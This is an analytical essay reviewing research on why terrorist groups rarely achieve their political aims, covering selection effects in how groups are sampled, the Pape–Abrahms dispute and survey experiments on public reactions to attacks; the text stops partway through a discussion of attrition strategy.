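# Selection effects behind the poor political record of terrorist groups

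## What the record of terrorist groups shows

Terrorism is deliberate violence against civilians by a non-state group, meant to influence a wider audience. Groups that use it usually announce a political aim, such as an independent state, the departure of foreign troops or the overthrow of a government. Since the early 2000s, several political scientists have used lists of these groups to count how many got what they demanded. In most of these counts, the share was about one in ten or lower.

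The poor political record of terrorist groups is puzzling because some of the groups that failed were very good at killing. Robert Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, put the toll of al-Qaida's campaign against the United States at 3,329 dead in five suicide attacks by the end of 2001. Max Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, compared al-Qaida's four stated aims with what had happened. He credited it with a "limited success" in removing US forces from the Persian Gulf but found no progress on the other three aims: breaking US ties with Israel, breaking US ties with Muslim rulers whom al-Qaida regards as apostates, and sparing Muslims from what it calls Crusader wars.

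### Terrorism, guerrilla attacks and political success

A guerrilla attack is an attack by a non-state group on military or government targets, so it differs from terrorism in its victims. Palestinian militants committed terrorism when they killed eleven members of the Israeli Olympic team at the 1972 Munich Games. Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia movement, carried out a guerrilla attack when it bombed the barracks of the US Marines in Beirut in 1983.

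Political success means achieving a stated political aim, in whole or in part. Hezbollah succeeded in this sense when American and French troops left Lebanon, as it had wanted. Publicity, recruits and survival do not count, though terrorism often produces them. After the Munich Olympics attack, the United Nations General Assembly invited the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to address it, and the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman doubts that the Palestinians would have had that reception without international terrorism. Abrahms cites the episode and accepts that terrorism often wins attention, but does not count attention as political success.

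Many groups attack both civilian and military targets, so the label "terrorist group" is loose. The US State Department applies it to any group that deliberately attacks noncombatants, even if most of the group's attacks are on soldiers. Pape defines terrorism more broadly, as violence by a non-state organisation to cause fear in a target audience, whether or not the victims are civilians. The Beirut bombing is terrorism by Pape's definition but a guerrilla attack by the one used here. This matters when counting successes, because Pape and Abrahms both include Hezbollah's victory in Lebanon.

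### The main counts

Abrahms identified 42 political aims among the 28 groups that the State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. Abrahms graded each aim as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success, and counted the top two grades as successes. Only three aims, or 7 percent, qualified. Hezbollah had two of them, when foreign peacekeepers left Lebanon in 1984 and when the Israeli army left the south of the country in 2000. The third belonged to the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka that from 1990 controlled much of the territory it wanted for a Tamil state. Both groups mostly attacked military targets, and Abrahms bases an explanation of why terrorism fails on this pattern.

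Groups achieved limited success on four more aims. Counting these as successes raises the success rate to 17 percent. Abrahms describes them as neither successes nor failures, so they should arguably be excluded, which gives 3 successes in 38 aims, or 8 percent.

In other respects the scoring rules favoured the groups. Abrahms credited terrorism with every success, even when other factors contributed, and did not mark groups down when their attacks provoked damaging reprisals. Lack of time does not explain much of the poor record either, because the groups had been active since 1978 on average and only four had started after 1990.

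*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a monograph from the American research organisation RAND, is the largest of the counts. It lists 648 groups that existed at some point between 1968 and 2006 and records the main reason each one ended, if it had. In 2006, 244 groups were still active. Another 136 had splintered, meaning their members carried on with terrorism in other groups. The remaining 268 groups had ended, and most of their members had given up terrorism. Of these, 114 joined the political process or turned to peaceful activism, 107 were defeated by police and intelligence work, 27 won, and 20 were defeated by military force.

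Those 27 victories are reported both as 4 percent of all 648 groups and as 10 percent of the 268 groups whose members mostly gave up terrorism. Both figures are correct, but the lower one counts every group still fighting in 2006 as a failure, and the higher one leaves out both those groups and the groups that splintered. The victories are 7 percent of the 404 groups that had ended, including those that splintered, though the 10 percent figure is easily misread as that share.

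Jones and Libicki's count of victories includes groups that got what they wanted without doing anything to bring it about. The Armenian Resistance Group, for example, wanted an independent Armenia and disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed. They judge that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the victories, with the African National Congress in South Africa as a significant exception. Their list also begins in 1968, so it omits several earlier victories that writers on the subject often cite, such as those of the Irgun against the British in Palestine and the National Liberation Front against the French in Algeria.

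But some partial successes are probably among the 114 groups that ended through politics. The FMLN, a guerrilla movement in El Salvador, began to disarm after a 1992 peace agreement that provided for reform of the army and police. M-19 in Colombia settled with the government and took part in talks on a new constitution. If such gains count as political success, 10 percent is too low. Adding all 114 to the 27 would be just as wrong, because the category also includes tiny groups that committed a few attacks in protest at some policy and then stopped.

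The groups that won had fairly narrow aims. In Abrahms's sample, groups achieved three of the eight territorial aims but none of the aims to destroy a state or remake its political system. Jones and Libicki found that no group seeking a social revolution or an empire across several countries had won.

Audrey Kurth Cronin's book *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) covers 457 groups and reaches a similar conclusion. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a survey of the research, reports that between 7 and 13 percent of groups achieved some or all of their aims in the studies by Cronin, by Jones and Libicki, and by Leonard Weinberg (2012). Fewer than 18 percent of Cronin's groups entered negotiations, and only about a third of those talks produced a peace agreement.

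In *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends* (Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues, 2011), Abrahms welcomes the book's finding but objects that Cronin's figures do not show whether terrorism does worse than other forms of protest, or whether the tactic causes the low success rate at all. The objection is fair, and it applies beyond Cronin's book because a group's success rate does not show how the same groups would have fared had they done something else.

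### Why Pape counted six successes in eleven

One well-known count shows a much higher success rate. Pape collected 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and found that 179 belonged to 16 organised campaigns, 11 of which had ended. In six of those 11, the target state changed its policy in the direction the attackers wanted. Pape concluded that suicide terrorism was spreading because terrorists had learned that it works.

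The six cases vary widely in how much governments conceded. American and French troops left Lebanon entirely. Israel withdrew from much of Lebanon in 1985 but kept a strip six miles deep for another 15 years. During two campaigns by the Palestinian group Hamas, Israel withdrew from parts of Gaza in 1994 and agreed in 1995 to leave some West Bank towns. Sri Lanka opened talks with the Tamil Tigers without conceding independence. Israel released the Hamas leader Sheikh Ahmed Yassin in 1997.

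That last case hardly belongs on the list. Israel freed Yassin to get back agents whom Jordan had captured after they tried to assassinate another Hamas leader there. Pape finds no sign that even Hamas attributed the release to anything but American and Jordanian pressure.

The Gaza withdrawal is a better test because there are arguments on both sides. The Oslo Accords of 1993 required Israel to leave Gaza and Jericho by 13 April 1994. Israel missed the deadlines while the two sides argued over the size of the Palestinian police force and who could prosecute certain crimes. Hamas carried out suicide attacks on 6 and 13 April that killed 15 Israelis, and on 18 April the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw, in effect on the Palestinian terms. On the day of the second attack, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin had said that Israel's only response was to accelerate the negotiations. The attacks may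 well have affected the timing and terms of the withdrawal. But Israel had already agreed to leave, and Hamas had announced the attacks as revenge for a massacre of Palestinians in Hebron and did not expect them to lead to a withdrawal.

Hamas's stated aim was Israel's departure from the whole of Palestine, so the gain was small by comparison. Pape acknowledges that most of the concessions were modest and reversible, and that Israeli settlement in the occupied territories almost doubled over the same years. Abrahms puts the growth in the number of settlers at 167 percent and criticises Pape for counting the two withdrawals as victories.

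Most of the gap between Pape's and Abrahms's counts comes from how they define success. Pape counts a partial withdrawal as a success for the campaign that preceded it. Abrahms judges Hamas by how far it got towards a state in all of historic Palestine, rates the result a "limited success", and leaves the case out of the successes. Applying a stricter standard to Pape's cases brings his count most of the way down to the others.

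| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrahms | Stated aims of 28 groups | Aim met in full or in large part | 3 of 42 (7%) |
| Abrahms | Stated aims of 28 groups | Any noticeable progress | 7 of 42 (17%) |
| Jones and Libicki | All groups, 1968–2006 | Group ended in victory | 27 of 648 (4%) |
| Jones and Libicki | Groups whose members mostly gave up terrorism | Group ended in victory | 27 of 268 (10%) |
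| Pape | Completed suicide campaigns | Any significant concession | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Pape | Completed suicide campaigns | Territorial aim met at least in part | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Pape | Completed suicide campaigns | Territorial aim met in full | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The 9 percent figure is not very reliable because it comes from only 11 campaigns, so a single case changes it by nine percentage points. Four groups carried out all 11 campaigns, and Hamas alone carried out four. Abrahms notes that ten of the campaigns targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey.

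Pape also had a different question in mind, which was why groups were taking up suicide attacks. The answer depends on whether they could reasonably believe that earlier attacks had worked. A withdrawal a few weeks after a bombing can support that belief even if the bombing changed only the date of the withdrawal. The six cases are useful evidence about what terrorists learned, but much weaker evidence that suicide terrorism achieves its aims.

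How strictly a study defines success determines both the rate it reports and whether terrorism looks more effective than other forms of coercion, since Pape and Abrahms use similar benchmarks. Pape considers a success rate of about half remarkable because military and economic coercion between states works less than a third of the time. Abrahms cites a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions, nearly five times his rate for terrorist groups. Neither comparison is worth much unless the sanctions studies treated partial gains as strictly as the terrorism studies did.

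The political scientist Peter Krause has called the dispute a "debate that wasn't". *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that, in Krause's 2013 analysis, most of the disagreement disappears once the studies use the same standard and account for how each chose its cases. Groups then rarely achieve the aims they say they are fighting for. Smaller gains, such as an invitation to talks, are more common, but they can leave a group far from a goal such as statehood. The same survey cites a 2014 study by Thomas of rebel groups in civil wars, which found that governments were more likely to invite a group to talks, and made more concessions in the following months, when the group attacked civilians more.

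These figures are also getting old. Wessel (2025), in *How Terrorism Ends*, a commentary on Cronin's book, argues that researchers should revisit the question with newer data. Terrorist attacks worldwide rose to a record in 2014 and then fell steeply, and the number of active groups peaked in 2016 before declining. Many groups have presumably ended since Cronin, and Jones and Libicki, drew up their lists, and how they ended could shift the percentages in either direction. Counts of groups also exclude lone attackers, who now carry out more than 90 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West.

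### Three explanations

Researchers explain the poor record in three ways. The first is that the tactic itself fails because attacks on civilians make governments less willing to give in. The second is that groups with few members, or little control over them, turn to terrorism and would mostly have lost whatever they did. The third is that people join and stay more for the company of fellow members than for any political result. All three can be partly true, even of a single group. A small group may start with poor prospects, make them worse by bombing civilians, and carry on because its members want to stay together.

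## How selection can make a tactic look worse than it is

If the groups that take up a tactic would mostly have lost anyway, the tactic will have a poor record even if it does no harm. Similarly, doctors give some drugs only to patients for whom everything else has failed, and many of those patients die. The death count alone could make such a drug look dangerous even if it helped, because the patients who took it were already sicker. A selection effect is a difference in results that comes from who uses a tactic or who gets into the data.

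To separate the selection effect from the effect of terrorism itself, take three success rates:

- U₁ is the share of campaigns using terrorism that succeeded.
- U₀ is the share of those same campaigns that would have succeeded if they had not used terrorism.
- N₀ is the share of campaigns without terrorism that succeeded.

The observed gap between users and non-users then splits into two parts:

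U₁ − N₀ = (U₁ − U₀) + (U₀ − N₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the tactic on the groups that used it. The second is the selection effect, the gap that would have existed if neither side had used terrorism. The equation always holds because U₀ cancels out, but nobody can observe U₀. For example, Hamas carried out its bombings, so no record exists of how it would have fared without them.

### A worked example

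Imagine 500 strong campaigns and 500 weak ones. Strong campaigns succeed 30 percent of the time and weak ones 4 percent, whatever tactics they use. Only 50 of the strong campaigns choose terrorism, but 450 of the weak ones do.

| Campaigns | Successes with terrorism | Successes without terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15 of 50 (30%) | 135 of 450 (30%) |
| Weak | 18 of 450 (4%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
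| All | 33 of 500 (6.6%) | 137 of 500 (27.4%) |

Users of terrorism do 20.8 percentage points worse than non-users, even though terrorism changed no outcomes. U₁ and U₀ are both 6.6 percent, so the first bracket is zero and selection accounts for the whole gap.

In a second hypothetical case, 1,000 campaigns are all alike. Each has a 27.4 percent chance of success without terrorism and a 6.6 percent chance with it, and half of them use it. The totals are the same as before, with 33 successes among the 500 campaigns that use terrorism and 137 among the 500 that don't. But U₀ is now 27.4 percent, so terrorism accounts for the whole gap, and the campaigns that use it win 104 fewer victories than they would have without it. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish this case from the first.

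Comparing campaigns of equal strength distinguishes the two worlds. In the first, campaigns that use the tactic do as well as equally strong campaigns that don't. In the second, they do 20.8 points worse at every level of strength.

Selection can also combine with a real effect of the tactic. Suppose terrorism raised every user's chances by half, to 45 percent for strong campaigns and 6 percent for weak ones. Users would then succeed 9.9 percent of the time, far below the 27.4 percent for non-users, so the tactic would look harmful even though it helped. If terrorism instead halved its users' chances, their success rate would be 3.3 percent, and the tactic would account for only 3.3 points of the 24.1-point gap.

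Comparing campaigns of similar strength works only if researchers can measure strength well. Suppose they misjudged the strength of one campaign in five in the first world, regardless of tactics. Among the campaigns they rated weak, those that used terrorism would succeed about 5 percent of the time and those that didn't would succeed 22 percent of the time, because most of the latter would really be strong campaigns. Terrorism would still look harmful even though the researchers had tried to account for strength. Any other confounder missing from the data, such as an unusually stubborn government, can bias the comparison in the same way. Small samples also make the comparison unreliable. Only 50 weak campaigns in the example avoided terrorism and only two of those succeeded, so one more victory would raise their success rate from 4 to 6 percent.

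Abrahms found a gap of about the same size in his real data. He graded 42 aims. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28, while groups that mostly attacked military targets achieved three of their 14, or 21 percent. Abrahms concludes that terrorism's low success rate is inherent in the tactic. That follows only if the two kinds of group would otherwise have done about equally well, and the comparison does not adjust for their strength.

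He does answer a related objection, that terrorist groups coerce governments less successfully than states do because they are much weaker. He says this concedes that terrorist groups seldom change policy. He is right if the question is whether a particular group will probably get its way, since U₁ is enough to answer that. But whether the group would do better by giving up terrorism also depends on U₀.

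### Who chooses terrorism, and when

The direction of the bias depends on which groups choose the tactic. If weak groups are more likely to choose terrorism, as many researchers believe, a simple comparison makes the tactic look worse than it is. The bias would run the other way if strong groups were more likely to choose it.

Following one group over time does not necessarily remove the problem. A rebel army might start bombing civilians after it has begun losing battles. It would then do worse after the change of tactics than before, even though its decline began before the bombing. A group that took up terrorism when it was already close to victory would make the tactic look better than it is.

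### Who gets the terrorist label

Researchers studying terrorist groups need a list of them, and governments keep convenient ones. Abrahms used the State Department's list partly because a sample of famous cases would exaggerate how often terrorism succeeds. The best-known outcomes tend to be victories, such as the American withdrawal from Lebanon. He writes that the only selection bias in his sample would come from the State Department.

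That bias may be considerable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) lists three criteria for designation: a group must be foreign, it must engage in terrorism or keep the capability and intent to do so, and it must threaten American citizens or the defence, foreign relations or economic interests of the United States. Many groups that attack civilians could meet the first two, which leaves officials a good deal of discretion over the third.

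In *Seen Like a State* (2016), Chou found that the US government has used this discretion to label a disproportionate number of weak and politically unrepresentative groups as terrorists. Groups that look more like a state, because they are effective, representative and secular, have been less likely to be labelled. A sample from the American list will therefore contain too many groups with poor prospects, which lowers the success rate.

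Switching to another government's list does little to solve the problem. El Masri and Phillips (2021), in *Threat Perception, Policy Diffusion, and the Logic of Terrorist Group Designation*, studied which of several hundred militant groups appeared on the lists of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India, Pakistan and Russia. Neither the severity of a group's attacks nor its type of target generally explained whether governments listed it. Even suicide attacks had no robust link with listing. Most governments followed the United States, and Islamist groups were especially likely to be listed, even after the researchers controlled for many other traits.

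Governments' preference for listing Islamist groups may also lower the success rate. None of the groups in Abrahms's sample destroyed a state or remade its political system, and Islamist groups often have such aims. If governments are quicker to list groups with these aims, their lists will contain more groups seeking what hardly any group achieves. This is only a likely effect, since some Islamist groups, including Hezbollah, have also had territorial aims that they achieved.

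Academic definitions can have a similar result. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca (2011), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Terrorism*, distinguish two senses of the word. In the action sense, terrorism is a kind of violence that any group can commit. In the actor sense, a terrorist group is an underground organisation that controls no territory, which makes weakness part of the definition. Under the actor sense, the Tamil Tigers would drop out of the sample because they held territory, even though they attacked civilians, and Abrahms would lose one of his two successful groups.

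### Who loses the label

Groups can also leave a list by winning. The State Department listed the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) in 2014 as al-Nusrah Front, its earlier name. Its former leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, is now president of Syria. Rubio (2025), in *Revoking The Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation Of Hay’at Tahrir Al-Sham*, removed the group from the list, citing its announced dissolution and the new government's commitment to fight terrorism. The United States withdrew a separate terrorist designation of HTS on 24 August 2026, according to VOA's *Syria No Longer Designated State Sponsor of Terrorism* (2026).

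A researcher who sampled from the current list would therefore miss HTS, whose leader now runs a country. HTS came to power through a military offensive, so its victory is poor evidence that attacking civilians works. But omitting it would still lower the success rate calculated for listed groups.

Failed groups leave the list as well, and there are more of them. The Congressional Research Service's list of groups that the State Department had removed by September 2025 includes 11 of Abrahms's 28, among them the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the Basque separatists of ETA and the Abu Nidal Organization. None of the 11 had achieved an aim by Abrahms's grading. Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers were both still listed. Leaving out the 11 would change his result from 3 successes in 42 aims to 3 in 29, raising the rate from 7 to 10 percent. Removals from the list can bias a sample in either direction,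 and in this case they would have made terrorism look slightly more successful.

### Who survives into the sample

Abrahms's 28 groups had all remained active since 2001. He counts victories that they won before then, but his sample leaves out any group that won and then disbanded. Hezbollah qualified because it kept fighting after the peacekeepers and the Israeli army had left Lebanon, since it still aimed to destroy Israel. If it had wanted only the withdrawals and had dissolved in 2000, its two victories would not have been counted, and the success rate would have fallen to one aim in 39.

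Leaving out groups that won and stopped makes terrorism look less successful than it was, but leaving out groups that lost and stopped has the opposite effect. Jones and Libicki's list includes both kinds of group, and the share of victories among its ended groups is about the same as Abrahms's rate, so adding the missing groups would probably not have changed his result much. The comparison is loose, because Abrahms counted aims while Jones and Libicki counted groups, and because their list also leaves out groups that ended before 1968.

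Other studies use data on civil wars, which have the advantage of including rebels who did not use terrorism. These datasets usually include a conflict only once the fighting has killed a minimum number of people, often 25 in a year. The smallest groups never reach that threshold, and many of them have almost no chance of success. Leaving them out makes terrorism look more successful than it is across all the groups that use it. If a dataset omitted every weak campaign in the worked example, the success rate of those using terrorism would rise from 6.6 to 30 percent.

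The gap between users and non-users would also disappear in that case. The comparison would correctly show that terrorism had no effect on strong campaigns, but not what it does for weak ones. Results from civil wars may therefore be a poor guide to small underground groups, even when researchers have compared the rebels carefully.

A dataset that begins in 1989 omits the anticolonial wars, such as the one that the National Liberation Front won in Algeria, so it probably understates the success rate of groups that used terrorism. The effect on the gap between these groups and those that didn't use terrorism is less certain, because the dataset also omits anticolonial movements that won without much terrorism.

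### The dispute over Pape's data

The best-known argument about selection in this field concerns why groups use suicide attacks, not whether the attacks succeed. Pape studied 188 suicide attacks and concluded that such attacks are mainly a response to foreign occupation. In 178 of them, or 95 percent, the attackers wanted a state to withdraw its forces from what they saw as their homeland. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) object in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* that Pape collected only cases in which suicide terrorism occurred, so his data cannot show whether occupation makes it more likely.

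Their argument depends on distinguishing two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Pape's data show how likely it is that a suicide attack is motivated by occupation. His conclusion requires knowing how likely an attack motivated by occupation is to be a suicide attack, and how likely an attack with another motive is to be one. The attributable risk is the likelihood for occupation minus the likelihood for other motives. It can run from −1, if occupation rules out suicide attacks that would otherwise be certain, to 1, if occupation makes them certain and they never happen without it.

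Pape reported 4,155 terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2001, so 3,967 of them were not suicide attacks. His data do not record how many of these had occupation as their motive. Ashworth and colleagues therefore tried both extremes:

- If all 3,967 did, then 178 of 4,145 occupation-related attacks were suicide attacks, or about 4 percent. All ten of the remaining attacks were suicide attacks. The attributable risk is −0.957, and occupation makes suicide attacks much less likely.
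- If none did, then all 178 occupation-related attacks were suicide attacks, compared with 10 of the other 3,977. The attributable risk is close to 1, and occupation makes suicide attacks almost certain.

They give the full range as −0.957 to 0.944. The upper figure seems to be an error, since their own counts produce 0.997, but with either figure Pape's data are compatible with almost any relationship between occupation and suicide attacks.

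Neither extreme is realistic, and anyone who knows the history of terrorism could narrow the range, but only with information from outside Pape's data. Ashworth and colleagues also show how the same design could mislead researchers about religion. In their hypothetical example, every religious extremist group uses only suicide attacks, but such groups are rare and some secular groups use suicide attacks too. Secular groups could then carry out most suicide attacks, and a researcher who looked only at suicide attacks might decide that religion hardly mattered, even though every religious extremist group uses them.

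Pape (2008), in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism*, called the charge "simply wrong". He argued that he had not taken a sample, because he had collected every suicide attack in the period. The blog post *How (not) to study suicide terrorism* (2021) quotes the central sentence of his reply: "There is no such thing as sample bias in collecting a universe." Pape accepted that leaving out suicide campaigns that never happened limited what he could claim, but denied that it undermined the claims he had made. In extracts reprinted in Good Authority's *Reassessing the Reassessment of the Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, he adds that the 2003 article made no explicit effort to measure causal effects. His 2005 book, *Dying to Win*, did compare cases with and without suicide terrorism, and he complained that his critics had ignored it.

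The reply that Pape collected every suicide attack doesn't answer the objection. In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues explain that they objected to the population he studied, not to how well his cases represented suicide attacks. They argued that comparing occupied and unoccupied places requires data on both, including places with no suicide attacks.

They illustrate this with a parody of one of Pape's calculations. Pape had argued that the link between occupation and suicide terrorism would arise by chance less than once in 55,000 trials if a coin flip decided whether each case involved occupation. In the parody, a medical examiner finds that all 16 people who died in a small city last week drank water, and reports the same odds against coincidence. A coin flip is the wrong benchmark because nearly everyone drinks water. Similarly, Pape's result means little unless we know how common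 occupation is where nobody carries out suicide attacks.

Pape also maintained that occupation appears to be a necessary condition for suicide terrorism. Ashworth and colleagues reply that even a true necessary condition may be of little practical use. For example, a person must leave the house to be hit by a bus. They also doubt that occupation is necessary for suicide terrorism. A researcher who used Pape's method in 1986 would have found that Hezbollah had carried out every suicide attack since 1980 with a known perpetrator, and might have concluded that only Shia extremists use the tactic. The next year, the Tamil Tigers, who are neither Shia nor religious extremists, carried out their first suicide attack. Pakistan, which was not occupied by a foreign democracy, suffered 50 suicide attacks between the completion of Pape's book and 2008.

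The book's comparison of occupations is a better answer to the original criticism because it includes places without suicide terrorism, but its list of occupations is a weakness. Pape counts the American military presence on the Arabian peninsula as an occupation, which he must do for al-Qaida's attacks to fit his theory. But Ashworth and colleagues point out that he leaves out Germany, Japan and South Korea, where American troops were also stationed and no suicide campaign followed. Adding such cases would weaken the link between occupation and suicide attacks.

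Ashworth and colleagues warned that even complete data on all 4,155 terrorist attacks would not explain why groups turn to terrorism. Explaining that requires data on groups with similar grievances that did not use it. Researchers also need those groups to judge whether terrorism works, because those groups' outcomes supply N₀. Neither Pape's count of successful suicide campaigns nor Jones and Libicki's list includes them.

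## The view that attacking civilians defeats its own purpose

Abrahms argues that terrorism fails because attacks on civilians convince people in the target country that the attacker wants to destroy them. When a group bombs a city to win a province, they therefore see no point in giving it the province. If he is right, the tactic would harm even a group with good prospects.

### How people infer aims from harm

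The argument draws on correspondent inference theory, which the social psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how people judge each other's motives. Jones found that observers tend to assume a person wanted the effect their action had. In his example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet. She may only have wanted to keep out a draught.

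Abrahms applies the theory to terrorism in four steps:

1. An attack kills civilians, frightens many more people, hurts the economy and leads the government to restrict civil liberties.
2. People in the target country pay more attention to these effects than to the group's demands.
3. They conclude that the group wants the effects, and so wants to destroy their society or its values. Abrahms calls such aims maximalist.
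4. They expect a group with maximalist aims to keep attacking whatever it receives, so they oppose concessions.

People also have little other information to judge by. As openDemocracy's *Insurgency vs terrorism* points out, countries rarely know much about a terrorist group until it attacks them.

The same reasoning is less of a problem for a group that attacks an occupying army. People who infer the group's goals from the harm it does will conclude that it wants the soldiers to leave, which is often true.

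### Groups compared by their main target

Abrahms used RAND's records of attacks to sort his 28 groups by their main target. He counted police and diplomats as military targets and businesses as civilian ones. All three successes he counted were by groups that mostly attacked military targets.

Part of the difference could come from the groups' aims. Abrahms replies that groups attacking civilians failed even when they wanted only territory. But his sample contains just eight territorial aims. Groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their three, and the other groups achieved three of their five. If the three successes had fallen at random among the eight aims, all three would have gone to the other groups 18 percent of the time.

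The result also depends on how Abrahms graded the outcomes. Three of the four aims he graded as limited successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked civilians: al-Qaida, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Counting limited successes as successes raises the success rate for groups that mostly attacked civilians from 0 to 11 percent, and the rate for the other groups from 21 to 29 percent.

Abrahms finds the same pattern in the campaigns in Pape's book and says guerrilla groups won all the victories among them. That is true only if the concessions Pape credits to Hamas are excluded.

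### Russia, the United States and Israel

Three case studies provide more direct evidence about what people believed. In the Chechen war of 1994 to 1996, separatists mainly fought Russian troops inside Chechnya, and most Russians understood that the separatists wanted independence. About 70 percent of Russians opposed the war. President Boris Yeltsin, who was running for re-election, called for an end to military operations, and his approval rating rose from 21 to 52 percent in three months. An agreement in August 1996 gave Chechnya de facto independence.

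In September 1999, bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed 229 people. Nobody has definitively established who planted them, but the government blamed Chechens and most Russians agreed. Afterwards only 15 percent of Russians believed the Chechens were fighting for independence. During the first Chechen war, Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one, and after the bombings the ratio reversed. In a later poll, 71 percent still supported trading land for peace in principle, but most no longer trusted the Chechens to keep such a deal. The most common reason they gave was the terrorist acts.

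This fits the theory well, but the bombings were not the only change. Chechen-led fighters had invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan a month earlier, which gave Russians another reason to doubt that independence would satisfy them. Chechen fighters had also used terrorism in the first war. In June 1995, they seized more than a thousand hostages at a hospital in Budyonnovsk, and the Russian government agreed to a ceasefire and talks in exchange for their release.

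Abrahms's second case is the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida's leader, mostly complained about American policy in the Muslim world and denied that he was attacking American freedom. But in one poll, only 15 percent of Americans agreed that their country's foreign policies were partly the reason for the attacks. President George W. Bush's statements about the terrorists' aims matched the effects of the attacks. When people were afraid to fly, he said the terrorists wanted them to stop flying, and when the economy shrank, he said they had wanted that too.

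Bush drew the same conclusion even when the attacker was unknown. Asked about the anthrax letters in October 2001, he said he had no direct evidence of a link to al-Qaida, but that both the letters and al-Qaida's attacks aimed to disrupt the American way of life. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the letters.

After the September 11 attacks, the United States increased its troops in the Persian Gulf fifteenfold and strengthened its ties with the Muslim rulers whom al-Qaida opposed. Abrahms accepts that the United States would never have met all of al-Qaida's demands. He argues only that Americans who took al-Qaida's grievances seriously would not have supported policies that made those grievances worse.

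The third case is the first intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation that began in December 1987. It had killed 20 Israeli civilians by January 1991, and only 15 percent of Palestinian demonstrations were violent. Yet 80 percent of Israelis thought the Palestinians' methods were mainly violent, and 66 percent thought the uprising was directed against the existence of Israel. Whatever their political affiliation, Israelis who saw the methods as mainly violent were more likely to believe that the Palestinians wanted to destroy Israel.

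That last finding is useful because it compares people living through the same events. But cause and effect could be reversed, since someone who already believes that Palestinians want to destroy Israel may notice violence more. Israel also agreed in 1993 to trade land for peace. Abrahms attributes this to American pressure and to Israeli worries about ruling a growing Palestinian population.

Abrahms calls the evidence from the three cases preliminary. The cases show how the mechanism could work but not how often it does, because he does not study a government that gave in after attacks on civilians. He also notes that Russians and Americans later became more willing to reduce their countries' involvement in Chechnya and the Muslim world. The inference may therefore weaken with time.

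### What survey experiments add

Young's *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* describes a US experiment in which Abrahms varied a group's conduct but not its demands. Every participant read about a group that had captured American hostages and promised to lay down its weapons if some of its members were released from prison. In one version the group left the hostages unharmed, and in the other it killed them.

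Participants who read about the killings were 20 percent more likely to give the group's preferences the most extreme rating on a seven-point scale. They were also 23 percent more likely to believe that the group would not disarm if it got what it wanted. Abrahms reports a similar result for a group that demanded a modest amount of money in ProSocial World's *Why Terrorists Are Misunderstood* (2023).

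This is good evidence for the third step of the mechanism and the beginning of the fourth, at least among Americans. Young cautions that Americans after September 11 may react differently from other people. The experiment compares killing civilians with sparing them, so it does not show whether killing soldiers would have made the group look less extreme.

In *Terrified or Enraged?*, Wayne (2023) compared responses to attacks on civilian and military targets. She showed 5,499 American adults either a neutral story or a fictitious news report of an attack that killed at least two people, set at either a shopping mall or a military base. The report of the base attack increased support for retaliation marginally more than the report of the mall attack, the opposite of what we would expect if attacking civilians carried a special penalty. Neither report had a significant effect on support for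 conciliation.

Wayne did not ask people what they thought the attackers wanted, so her experiment does not directly test whether they infer attackers' aims from the harm done. It also concerns a base inside the United States, whereas voters can end losses among soldiers stationed abroad by bringing them home, as happened in Lebanon. Still, the result counts somewhat against Abrahms's theory, which relies on a difference between civilian and military victims.

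Wayne offers another explanation for why governments refuse to concede. After reading about an attack, 62 percent of participants reported more anger than fear, and 18 percent reported the reverse. Prompting people to feel angry made them more likely to support retaliation as a punishment. People who want to punish an attacker may oppose concessions even if they understand the attacker's demands.

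The public may also sometimes be right that a group's aims are extreme. Young points out that many groups that use terrorism do have extreme goals, such as al-Qaida's wish for a global caliphate. If extreme groups are more likely to attack civilians, their aims could explain both the attacks and the failures. *Do the Means Match the Ends?* argues instead that groups with limited goals may be more likely to attack civilians, because they hope frightened voters will press their government to concede. If that is correct, the public is often wrong to infer extreme aims from attacks on civilians, and this mistake hurts groups that could have reached a settlement.

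### The routes by which terrorism is said to work

By contrast, Kydd and Walter (2006) begin *The Strategies of Terrorism* with the claim that terrorism often works. They argue that terrorists are too weak to impose their will by force but can change what other people believe about their strength and commitment. Words alone will not do this. If al-Qaida had threatened on 10 September 2001 to kill 3,000 Americans, it would have had much less impact than the attacks did.

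Kydd and Walter describe five strategies of terrorism: attrition, intimidation, provocation, spoiling and outbidding. Earlier writers also included advertising, meaning attacks that draw attention to a cause. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, in *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), argues that the benefits of terrorism help a group survive more than they help it win. Her argument is easiest to assess one strategy at a time.

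Attrition is the most direct route to political success. The group tries to show that it can keep inflicting harm until the government changes its policy. This works on an elected leader only if continued attacks do the leader more political damage than giving in would.

Gottfried's working paper *The Domestic Politics of Coercive Terrorism* (2013) tested that condition on 1,000 adults in Lebanon and 2,794 in the United States. They read about a car bomb that killed ten people and a group that demanded the release of one of its imprisoned leaders. Gottfried varied whether the government released him, whether nine more attacks followed within a year, and whether the political opposition praised or criticised the government.

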